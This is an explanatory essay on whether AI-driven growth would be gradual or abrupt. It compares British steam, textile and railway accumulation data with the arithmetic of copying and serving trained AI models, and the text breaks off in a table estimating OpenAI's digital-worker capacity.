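# Copyable software and slowly built physical capital: why AI growth may or may not be as gradual as the Industrial Revolution

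## The comparison and the ideas it rests on

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand work to powered machinery that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Economists and AI researchers now use it to gauge how advanced artificial intelligence might affect economic growth. Building a second steam engine took nearly as much iron, labor and time as building the first, whereas a trained AI model is a file of numbers (its "weights") that a computer can copy like any other file, at almost no cost. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters for growth.

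People outside AI now make the comparison too. On July 13, 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a short public statement with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories think AI could bring an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia on leave at the AI company Anthropic, added that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, and may have a few years to adapt to AI.

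The signatures are evidence that many economists take a fast transformation seriously, but not that they agree on why it would be fast, since the statement contains no mechanism. Axios attributes the broad support to wording that the organizers kept "tight and vague". One critic, John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, grants that AI might have big effects but objects to steering it. He brought up the steam engine to make a different point, saying he was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer its development.

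### The argument from copying, and the reply

The case for a fast transformation that starts from copying has three steps:

1. Industrial growth was gradual because people had to build its engines, mills and railways one after another.
2. Developers build a piece of software once, and further copies are nearly free.
3. So growth that comes from AI software could be abrupt.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse hold the abrupt view. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, they argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. A companion piece, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress alone could plausibly make AI advance faster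 and faster, even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

The reply is that a model can only do work when it runs on chips, inside a building, with a supply of electricity, and every running copy takes up some of each. Chips, data centers and power plants are physical capital, and people have to build them just as they had to build engines. Copying would then remove one bottleneck, but the time it takes to build this capital would still limit growth.

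Niall Kishtainy takes the gradual view in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025). He warns, based on the history of earlier technologies, that full effects require a broad reorganization of the economy, and mentions the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's gains came only after 1830. He also points out that much of the economy is physical, not informational. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) presents an economic model of hiring and new business with two similar limits on the expansion of AI activity: the availability of compute (the processing capacity of AI chips) and complements that firms have yet to finish, such as integration, customer access and financing.

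Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of a company that aims to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "intelligence explosion" is about as useful a phrase as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution. Yet he and his co-founder Ege Erdil also expect the economy to double every year or two, according to the episode notes for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025). Someone can therefore doubt that software will advance rapidly on its own and still expect much faster growth than the industrial era saw. The pace then depends on how long the hardware takes to build. Software could be far ahead of hardware at first. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as training ends, but years of work before there are millions of robots.

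### Gradual and abrupt as doubling times

People on both sides use words like "fast" loosely, so it helps to compare doubling times. A quantity's doubling time is roughly 0.69 divided by its yearly growth rate, so output growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. That rate is a natural benchmark because *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) estimates that labor-augmenting technology (technology that lets each worker produce more) has improved by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

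World average growth rates are of the same order of magnitude, with some acceleration. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a long-run database of national incomes to compute growth in world output per person. It was 0.54% a year before the second industrial revolution (which began around 1870), 1.20% after it, and 2.50% after the digital revolution of the 1970s. At these rates, output per person doubles in about 129, 58 and 28 years. Total output doubled sooner because population was also growing.

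In the comparison with AI, growth counts as gradual if total output takes twenty years or more to double (about 3.5% a year or less), and as abrupt if output doubles in five years or less (about 15% a year or more). Growth between those rates would be faster than the usual industrial pace but not a clear break from it. These cut-offs are a convention and don't come from economic theory.

By this standard, Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast is clearly abrupt, because a doubling every one or two years means growth of 41% to 100% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is harder to classify because it concerns technology, not output. A century of progress at 2% a year would multiply output per worker by about seven, or a little under three doublings. If the world made that much technological progress in five years and output kept up, output per worker would double about every 21 months. Whether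 output would keep up is the main uncertainty, because technology that requires new machines raises output only once somebody has built them.

Steady growth in the past does little to settle whether growth from AI will be gradual. Trammell and Korinek describe a roughly constant growth rate as one of the most robust regularities of the industrial era, but an anomaly over the longer span of history. Growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot accelerate again.

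### What copying makes cheap

The economics of copying goes back to the distinction between rival and nonrival goods, which Paul Romer put at the center of growth theory. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a loom or a ton of coal, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at once. The standard example in Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) is a design for a new product. The design may be expensive to create, but the cost of reproducing it with a photocopier or a disk drive is trivial by comparison.

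Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte computer disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double production, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours on the design, it might have come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. With two factories and 200 workers, it would then have doubled every input, including design effort, and tripled the storage it produced, from 2 million to 6 million megabytes a year. (Romer writes trillions of megabytes, evidently a slip for bytes.)

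In Romer's notation, output is F(A, X), where A is the nonrival inputs and X the rival ones, and F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). People who argue from copying tend to emphasize that a second factory can use A without paying for it again. But giving the same factory a second copy of the blueprint produces no extra drives.

The opening contrast between a steam engine and a model file is a little unfair, because the engine's design was also nonrival, and a draftsman could copy the drawings in a day or so. It would be fairer to compare the drawings with the file of weights, and the engine with a copy of the model running on its chips.

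AI is still new in that it makes some skills copyable, as designs already were. Romer contrasts a design with a human skill, the ability to add. The skill is rival because it is tied to a body that can be in only one place and cannot solve many problems at once, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. After one expensive course of training, a model's ability to write a program or translate a contract exists as a file, which can be copied without repeating the training. Each running copy still needs hardware, which plays the role of the worker's body.

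### How capital accumulates

The stock of physical capital changes according to a simple rule:

change in capital = investment − wear

or ΔK = I − δK, where K is the stock, I is what people build in a year and δ is the share of the stock that wears out. Take a country with 1,000 steam engines, workshops that build 80 a year, and a wear rate of 5%. In the first year it gains 80 engines and loses 50, so the stock grows by 3%. If the workshops never get any bigger, growth slows from there and the stock levels off at 1,600, where wear cancels all new building. To double the stock in a single year the country would need 1,050 new engines, about thirteen times what its workshops can make. Sustained growth in the number of engines therefore requires growth in the capacity to build engines, and that capacity is itself capital.

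The same arithmetic applies to chips and data centers, but AI might change the investment term. Trammell and Korinek write the accumulation of machines that can build more machines without human labor as sAK − dK, where A (unrelated to Romer's A) is the number of machines one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that goes into new machines, and d is the wear rate. Investment then rises in proportion to the stock, so the stock grows at the constant rate sA − d instead of leveling off. They conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone has less certain effects and may not bring about the transformation by itself. This weakens any case for abrupt growth that rests entirely on software.

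The claim that industrial growth was gradual because capital had to accumulate also needs qualification. According to a note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, capital and output have grown at about the same pace over the past two centuries, but owners of capital receive only about a quarter of all income. Standard growth accounting uses that share as the weight on capital. If capital and output both grow at 2% a year, accumulation accounts for about half a percentage point of output growth, and greater efficiency accounts for most of the rest. Building machines could still have limited the speed of growth if the gains in efficiency had to be built into new machines.

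### Better machines and better use of old ones

Robert Solow, who founded modern growth accounting, argued in a 1960 paper that many innovations have no effect until somebody puts them into new durable equipment (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic, *Accounting for Growth*, 2001). His earlier model had treated technical progress as improving old and new equipment alike, as a time-and-motion study might. Economists call improvements that require new equipment embodied, and those that raise the output of existing equipment disembodied.

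Suppose a mill has 100 looms and an inventor designs one that weaves 50% more cloth. If the owner replaces ten looms a year, output is up 5% after the first year and reaches the full 50% after ten years. If the inventor had instead found a better way to run the existing looms, with the same 50% gain and just as easy to describe on paper, the owner could have had all of the gain within weeks.

Economists are less sure how much embodiment matters in practice than the example suggests. Solow (2001), in *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, recalled that the idea seemed like common sense (better jet-engine technology couldn't help until airlines bought jets) but that for decades it was hardly detectable in the data. One reason is that the effect works through the average age of equipment, which barely changes when investment is steady. Another is that firms can sometimes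 retrofit old equipment cheaply, and then embodiment matters little. Interest revived when economists began to track the quality-adjusted price of new equipment relative to consumer goods. Greenwood and Jovanovic infer from this relative price that equipment technology improved by about 4% a year in the postwar United States, and society benefits from that kind of improvement only to the extent that it invests.

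AI has both kinds of improvement. A more efficient chip is embodied progress, and data centers benefit as they buy and install it. A better model, or a better program for running the same model, is disembodied progress because operators can load it onto chips they already own. In Solow's terms, this is retrofitting the whole installed stock at almost no cost. Such improvements support the case for abrupt growth more strongly than copying does, because a better file can raise the output of every chip in a data center already running at capacity, while another copy of the same file adds nothing.

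### Training and inference

AI developers use computing hardware for training and inference. Training produces a model by running enormous numbers of calculations over data and adjusting the model's weights until it performs well. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question, write code or control a machine. The cost of training is mostly incurred once per model, whereas inference adds a cost for each piece of work.

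Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as capital that is expensive to develop and cheap to replicate, which a firm can often deploy to millions of users at minimal additional cost. This is a fair description of a model's weights, but it understates the cost of running the service, because each request uses processing time and electricity, and long tasks use much more than short ones.

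The split resembles one that Greenwood and Jovanovic draw for technology in general. Society pays to invent a technology once, but each user has to pay to implement it, both in equipment and in learning. They cite an estimate by Jovanovic that implementation costs in the United States are about 20 times research costs. If a similar ratio held for AI, making invention cheap would leave most of the total cost in place. The ratio might well fall, though, because much of the old implementation cost was people learning to use the technology, and a model that can do the work itself comes with much of that learning already done. Copying the model does not reduce the cost of equipment.

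## How steam engines, mills and railways accumulated in Britain

British records allow a rough check of whether industrial growth was gradual because people had to build engines, mills and railways one after another. Steam engines accumulated slowly, but power looms and railways accumulated several times faster. The usual explanation for steam's slow spread is that it was poor value for money for decades, and that construction time mattered little.

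### Steam power from 1760 to 1907

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, when British mines already used the older and much less efficient Newcomen engine to pump out water. The standard estimates of what followed come from Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, and its published version, Crafts (2004), which adds steamships and corrects some figures. Crafts takes his horsepower series from J. W. Kanefsky's 1979 doctoral thesis and accepts it as broadly accurate, although records are thin between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when the first returns under the Factory Acts appeared, and again after 1870. The last two columns below are calculated from the horsepower figures.

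| Year | Steam (hp) | Water (hp) | Wind (hp) | Yearly growth of steam since the previous date | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | | |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | 5.2% | 13 years |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 6.3% | 11 years |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 4.2% | 17 years |

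Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. Each supplied 165,000 horsepower that year. (The working paper gives 160,000, but the published figure of 165,000 fits the stated total.) Steam engines then made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used almost none.

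Steam power grew by about 5% a year, doubling every 13 to 14 years, from 1830 to the end of the series, which Crafts treats as 1910. It had grown at nearly the same rate before 1830. Steam mattered little in the early decades mainly because it started from almost nothing. At 5% a year, 5,000 horsepower takes about 70 years to grow to 165,000. Total power from steam, water and wind grew by only 1.7% a year up to 1800, because steam was still a small part of it, and by 4.7% a year between 1830 and 1870, when steam was most of it.

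Britain added a net 4,300 steam horsepower a year between 1800 and 1830, 47,000 a year between 1830 and 1870, and 205,000 a year after that. So the capacity to build engines grew along with the stock of engines.

### What steam added to growth

Growth accounting splits the growth of output per worker into parts and assigns each part to a source. For steam, Crafts adds two terms:

steam's contribution = (s × growth of steam capital per worker) + (v × efficiency growth in steam power)

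Here s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam capital, and v is the value of the steam sector's output relative to GDP. The first term is the gain from giving each worker more steam equipment, and the second is the gain from getting the same power or transport at lower cost.

For stationary engines (the kind in mines and mills), he estimates the second term from the "social saving", a measure economic historians had popularised in their work on railways. It is the extra amount the economy would have spent to get the same power at the old cost. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. Multiplying the difference by 9.659 million horsepower gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the forty years. Over the same period, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9%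 a year and engine owners received 2.2% of national income, so the first term is 0.09 points and the total is 0.14 points a year.

His full results, in percentage points of yearly growth in output per worker, are these:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 |
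| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked in 1850–1870, 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent. This fits both the lag of about 80 years given in the paper's text and the lag of about a hundred years given in its abstract. Even at its peak, steam added less to yearly growth than the 0.68 percentage points that computers and telecommunications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

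Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, puts the growth of output per worker at 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830 and 0.92% between 1830 and 1860. Steam therefore accounts for less than a tenth of that growth in the earlier period and a little under a third in the later one. Total output grew by 1.2% a year in 1770–1800, 1.6% in 1800–1830 and 2.3% in 1830–1860, rates at which it would double in roughly 58, 43 and 30 years. All three doubling times are longer than the twenty-year cut-off, so the growth counts as gradual.

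The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that investors who put money into railways would otherwise have earned a normal return on something else, so only the efficiency gain should be credited to the new technology. By that argument the first term should not count. Without it, steam's contribution in 1850–1870 falls from 0.41 to 0.21 points, though that period is still the peak. About half of steam's effect at its height came from the accumulation of engines, track and ships, and half from their becoming cheaper and better. In 1830–1850, when Britain was laying its main railway lines, accumulation accounted for about four-fifths of the effect.

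More seriously, the estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial centers. Spillovers may well have been larger after 1850, as better engines let manufacturers concentrate in cities. Counting them would raise steam's total contribution and shift more of it to later years.

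### Mills, spindles and looms

Cotton was the first industry to mechanize on a large scale, and people at the time counted its equipment. A table first printed in 1847, Burn's *Number of Cotton Factories in Great Britain, 1787 and 1835*, lists 143 mills in 1787 and 1,235 at work in 1835. (With Ireland the later figure is 1,263, and another 42 mills stood empty.) The number of mills grew by about 4.5% a year, doubling every 15 years, which was close to the pace of steam power. In Lancashire, the center of the industry, it grew from 41 to 683, doubling every 12 years.

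Counts of spindles, each of which twists and winds one thread, are more informative than counts of mills because they capture changes inside the mills. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) brings together contemporary estimates of about 2.4 million machine spindles in 1789, 4.7 million in 1811 and 17.5 million in 1845. The number doubled roughly every 20 years over the whole period. The 1811 figure is probably too low. It comes from a survey by Samuel Crompton, who left out the English Midlands and was seeking compensation from Parliament for the success of the spinning machine he had invented, the mule.

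The mule itself spread far faster than the total. Crompton's design became public in 1780. Richard Arkwright, a rival inventor, put the number of mule spindles at about 4,000 in 1784, and the merchant Patrick Colquhoun put it at 50,000 in 1787 and 700,000 in 1789. If Colquhoun was right, the stock grew fourteenfold in two years. Maw and colleagues call such contemporary figures untested, and the 1789 estimate could be far from the true number. Even if it were three times too high, mule spindles would have more than quadrupled in two years, much faster than any growth in the horsepower series.

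Early spinning mules were small enough to use at home or in converted buildings. This helped them spread, because spinners could add one without building a mill. By 1811, about 90% of the spindles in Crompton's survey were on mules, and the older spinning jenny had almost disappeared.

Maw and colleagues also studied how spinning machines changed after their invention, using 1,465 newspaper advertisements from 1780 to 1835 that offered more than 20,000 of them for sale. They conclude that historians have overstated how much the initial move from hand to machine spinning raised productivity. Larger gains came later, as makers produced bigger and faster machines that needed fewer workers. Most of this progress was built into the newer machines.

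Power looms spread slowly at first, then rapidly. William Horrocks patented an improved power loom in 1802, but in 1818 the district around Manchester still had only about 2,000 steam looms, in 14 factories, according to an 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook. By 1821 it had 5,732, in 32 factories, which is growth of about 42% a year, or a doubling every two years. The same account puts the number in Great Britain soon afterward at at least 10,000, and Spartacus Educational's *Power Loom* gives 250,000 cotton power looms by 1850. On these figures, the national stock doubled about every six years for a quarter of a century.

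The looms displaced handloom weavers on a similar schedule. The number of weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, according to figures that Crafts takes from the economic historian Robert Allen. To explain the timing, Allen argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (2018) that cheap machine-spun yarn raised the weavers' earnings in the 1790s, which made it profitable to develop even a fairly inefficient machine to replace them.

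### Why steam spread slowly

A stationary engine typically took months to make and erect, and a mill took a year or two to build and equip. These are rough estimates, not measured averages, but the Manchester district could hardly have gone from 14 weaving factories to 32 in three years if each had taken much longer to build.

A lead time of a year or two can't by itself hold growth down to 5% a year, because builders can work on many projects at once. A country whose workshops could fill every order within a year could double its stock of engines in a year. Construction could have been the limit only if workshops were unable to expand in line with orders, and engines would then be expected to become more expensive when orders surged. Instead, they became cheaper. Net additions of steam power were about eleven times as large in 1830–1870 as in 1800–1830, while the capital cost of a horsepower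 in a Lancashire textile mill fell from £60 to £25, in the estimates that Crafts collects.

Crafts puts the blame elsewhere. He attributes the slow diffusion of steam to "its lack of cost effectiveness in the era of low pressure steam". His estimates of the cost of one horsepower in current pounds show why (the 1760 figures are for a Newcomen engine in a mine, the rest for a textile mill in an area with cheap coal):

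| Cost of one horsepower (£) | 1760 | 1800 | 1830 | 1850 | 1870 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To buy and install | 42 | 56 | 60 | 37 | 25 | 15 |
| Per year, including interest, wear, coal and labor | 33.5 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Watt's engine was a big improvement, but the yearly cost then did not fall for thirty years. Most of that cost came from running the engine. If interest and wear came to 10% of the capital cost, they would account for £6 of the £20.4 yearly cost in 1830. Coal, labor and other running expenses would make up the rest, so an engine would have been fairly expensive to use even if it had been free.

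Steam technology was immature, and more workshops could not have fixed that. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and a Watt engine burned 12.5. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, and very high-pressure engines cut it to 2 in the early twentieth. (The working paper gives these figures per year, which the published version corrects to per hour.) High pressure needed much better boilers. The engineer Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in the early nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, but they became economical in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, once the theory of heat explained why it worked.

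The Cornish engine shows that adoption depended on demand as well as technical knowledge. By the early 1830s, Cornish engineers had improved their engines enough to save £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire mill owners did not adopt the design because their coal was much cheaper, their machinery needed a very reliable source of power, and the Cornish engine would have added fixed costs.

Steam also had to compete with water power, which grew from 70,000 horsepower in 1760 to 165,000 in 1830 and kept growing until at least 1870. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) reports that water remained cheaper for most users for a long time. It cites an estimate by the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's invention. The same happened a little later in the United States, where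 steam became cheaper than water for manufacturers in most locations only in the 1850s and supplied more power than water only from the 1860s.

Crafts reports that owners upgraded many existing engines to higher pressures once these became practical, and that the price of steam power had roughly halved by the mid-1850s. The upgrades still required new boilers and mechanics' time at every site.

I find the cost explanation convincing for the level of steam use, but it explains less about the growth rate. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year in 1800–1830, when costs were flat, and by 5.2% a year in 1850–1870, when efficiency was rising by 3.5% a year. If cost alone determined growth, it should have sped up more. Other factors must have kept steam growing at a fairly steady rate, and some of them could be limits on supply.

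A shortage of savings might have slowed all building in Britain, but it is unlikely to explain why there were so few steam engines in particular. According to Crafts, Britain's total capital stock grew by only 1.2% a year between 1770 and 1800 and 1.7% a year between 1800 and 1830, before growth rose to 2.9% a year over the next thirty years. But engines were a small expense. At £60 per horsepower, doubling the country's steam power in 1830 would have cost about £10 million, and British investors put roughly fifteen times that into railways over the next 25 years.

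A shortage of skilled mechanics is harder to rule out. Specialist makers of textile machinery began to appear only in the 1790s, and Maw and colleagues describe the early firms as often small and short-lived. They also note that entrepreneurs needed time to learn about the new technology and find the resources for factories, and that managers and workers needed experience to get the most out of the machines, though historians disagree about how much such learning mattered. The capital cost of a horsepower rose from £56 in 1800 to £60 in 1830 while prices in general were falling, as one would expect if people who could build engines were scarce. If they were, the shortage eased after 1830, because the cost then fell quickly.

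### Railways as a test case

Railways needed far more construction than mill engines. A line required land, cuttings, bridges, track and stations before it could carry trains. If industrial growth was gradual because of build time, railways should have accumulated more slowly than mill engines.

The first major scheme was the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, about 31 miles long, which opened in September 1830, a little over four years after Parliament authorized it in May 1826. By the early 1850s, roughly twenty years after it opened, Britain had about 7,000 miles of railway, including the main trunk routes, because many companies built at the same time. A single company building one such line after another at the same pace would have needed nearly a thousand years to lay that much. By 1855 the capital in railways was equal to 30% of GDP, according to Crafts.

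Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year, doubling about every three years. This is the best scholarly measure of the boom, but a twenty-year average hides the peak. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* reports that investment rose from 5% of British GDP in 1844 to 13% in 1847, then fell by half when the bubble burst, while unemployment doubled. The track built during the mania remained and formed the backbone of the English network.

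So Britain could still multiply one kind of capital abruptly, even though construction was slow and labor-intensive and a typical project had a four-year lead time. It needed investors who expected to make money, though they were too optimistic, and Crafts describes the profits as quite modest. That rapid growth is fairly strong evidence that build time alone did not hold Britain to a doubling of steam power every 13 or 14 years.

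Railways also show that one kind of capital can build up abruptly and still add little to total output. While railway capital was doubling every three years, it added only 0.14 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker, because railway profits averaged only about 0.6% of national income in 1830–1850. Multiplying 22.8% growth by a 0.6% share gives 0.14. By the time railways were a large part of the economy, the boom was over. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year in 1850–1870 and by 0.4% a year after that.

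Railways grew quickly while the sector was small and slowly once it was large, so they never gave the economy a sudden push. A doubling every three years would have shown up in total output only if it had continued until railways, or other things built at the same speed, made up a large share of all capital. Demand ran out long before that, because a country needs only a limited number of lines between any two cities.

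After 1870 most of the gain came from using the network better. Trains ran about 60 million miles a year in the early 1850s, 200 million in the mid-1870s and a little over 400 million in 1910. Railway capital per worker hardly grew during the last doubling. Better signals, brakes, engines and track let companies run faster and heavier trains closer together.

### Land and the inputs that could multiply

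Crafts's estimates leave something unexplained. If steam did so little before 1830, and efficiency in general improved by only 0.3% to 0.4% a year, it isn't obvious why Britain could support a fast-growing population without falling wages, which earlier centuries could not. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, offer an answer. They model English output as

Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1−α−β)

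where Z is land (a fixed amount), K is capital, L is labor and A is productivity. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, and the model allows them to change after 1760. Data on land rents, wages and the capital stock pin them down. Labor and capital grew explosively after 1760, and if land had remained as important as before, rents should have soared. They rose only modestly.

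In the model, the exponent on land therefore falls from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860, while the exponent on capital rises from 0.23 to 0.35. If a country doubles both its capital and its workforce on the same land, output rises by about 38% with the old exponents and about 64% with the new ones. An economy that depends less on land gains more from adding capital and workers, even if people become no more inventive.

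On this account, productivity grew by about 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860, up from 2% per decade over the previous two centuries. Holding the exponents constant raises the 5% estimate to 16%. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that whether the difference counts as productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed the model is, so the result is more a description of the acceleration than a competing measurement of it.

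Their proposed mechanism is energy. Before coal, most energy came from people, draft animals and firewood, all of which need land for food, fodder or trees. Energy use in England and Wales rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850, and coal supplied nearly all of the increase. They name the steam engine as the main driving force. For the period before 1830, this fits poorly with Crafts's figures, and I think coal itself deserves more of the credit. Even if all 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800 had come from Newcomen engines running day and night all year, the engines would have burned less than a third of the coal the country used. Most coal was burned to heat homes and provide heat for industry, though engines helped make that coal available by draining the mines.

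Nobody could build more land, so depending less on it removed a limit that investment could do little about. People could add mills, engines and track as fast as they chose to pay for them, and the capital stock did grow faster, at 2.9% a year in 1830–1860. But because capital was only one of several inputs, doubling the number of engines, mills and miles of track with the same number of workers would have raised output by about 27%, using the exponents of 1860.

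## What it takes to copy a trained model and run the copies

Britain's steam power doubled every 11 to 13 years between 1800 and 1870. In about two minutes, an AI company can double the number of machines that hold a copy of a trained model. Finding enough chips to run the copies is harder.

### Copying and loading the file

A model's weights are a long list of numbers called parameters, so the file size is the number of parameters times the space each one takes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Performance*. Its weights would take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter, a common format for running large models, or 0.8 terabytes in a coarser format that uses half a byte.

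A 100-gigabit network link, ordinary equipment in a data center, carries 100 billion bits a second. A 1.6-terabyte file is 12.8 trillion bits, so it takes 128 seconds to send. Each machine with the file can send it to another, so the number of machines with a copy can double every 128 seconds.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, counts about 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. At 72 chips per rack, they would fill about 47,000 racks. If the number of racks holding DeepSeek V4 Pro started at one and doubled each round, the model would be on all of them after sixteen rounds, which would take 34 minutes. This assumes that every link runs at full speed, even between continents, and it leaves out the time operators take to test a new model before they move users to it. But even if the whole process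 took a week, it would take far less time than making the chips did.

The next step is to load the weights into the fast memory beside the chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit of AI computing power, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a 1.6-terabyte model needs at least 20 of them. The chips load at the same time, each taking a twentieth of the file. If each reads 10 gigabytes a second, loading takes 8 seconds, although starting the software that runs the model can bring the total to several minutes.

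The model can then serve users. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Reading a weight takes as long for one user as for many, so operators compute the next token for many users together. A single loaded set of weights can therefore support hundreds of conversations or agents at once. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) Each session counts as a running copy because it does separate work, even though the sessions share weights.

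### What limits the number of running copies

Every session needs its own memory for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the text the model has already read so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache and the weights both need space in the memory beside the chip, which NVIDIA (2026) describes as the fastest, most expensive and most contested kind. Agents put particular strain on this memory. SemiAnalysis explains that each step of an agent's session adds text to everything that came before, so nearly all of the input to a late step is old text. The system can reuse the cached results for that text if it has room to store them.

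A rack of 72 GB300 chips has about 20 terabytes of fast memory. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up 1.6 terabytes, leaving 18.4. If each agent's cache needs 10 gigabytes (an illustrative figure, since it varies a lot with the model and session length), the rack has room for 1,840 agents. Loading a second copy of the weights would cut that to 1,680.

The rack may also run out of speed before it runs out of memory. Suppose it can generate 60,000 tokens a second in total and users want at least 50 tokens a second from each agent. It can then serve only 1,200 agents, however much memory is free. Roughly:

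running copies = the smaller of (M − W) / c and R / r

where M is the total memory, W the size of the weights, c the cache for each session, R the number of tokens the chips can generate in a second and r the number each session needs.

The two limits interact because a chip generates more tokens per second when it works on many sessions together, which takes more memory. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a chip serving a language model often uses only a small part of both its processing speed and its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read data), because its memory can't hold enough sessions to keep it busy. Chipmakers can therefore raise the number of copies per chip by adding memory, even if the arithmetic gets no faster.

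How much work a set of copies can do depends on their speed as well as their number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a given system to find the largest number of agents the system can run at once while each meets targets for speed and response time. It reports the result per megawatt, since power is increasingly scarce. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model, each at 50 times human thinking speed. Together, they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies running at human speed.

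The number of tasks a data center can finish also depends on how much work each task takes. Quartz (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that coding agents use 1,000 times more tokens per task than ordinary chat and code questions. A data center that switched from chat to agents would finish far fewer tasks, but probably not a thousand times fewer, because many of the agents' tokens are likely to be cached text, which takes much less computation to process than new text.

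### Two estimates of how many copies could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run. A digital worker here means enough AI activity to match one person's working day, counting only tasks that AI can already do.

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips at the time and used about 44% of that capacity, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, for inference. Epoch AI assumed that these chips ran at only 5% to 30% of their top speed, which gave about 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5 does two calculations per token for each parameter it uses, and Epoch AI guessed that it uses 50 billion to 300 billion parameters at a time. Each token would then take 100 billion to 600 billion calculations, so the chips could generate 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day, came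 to about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two to get 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is the least certain step. People think at about 380 words a minute, which is around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, but one of GPT-5's tokens may not be worth as much as a human one. So Epoch AI also used tests by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete. GPT-5 spent 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. These are the results, along with one from an older method based on the human brain:

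| Measure of one person's working day | Amount needed per worker | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
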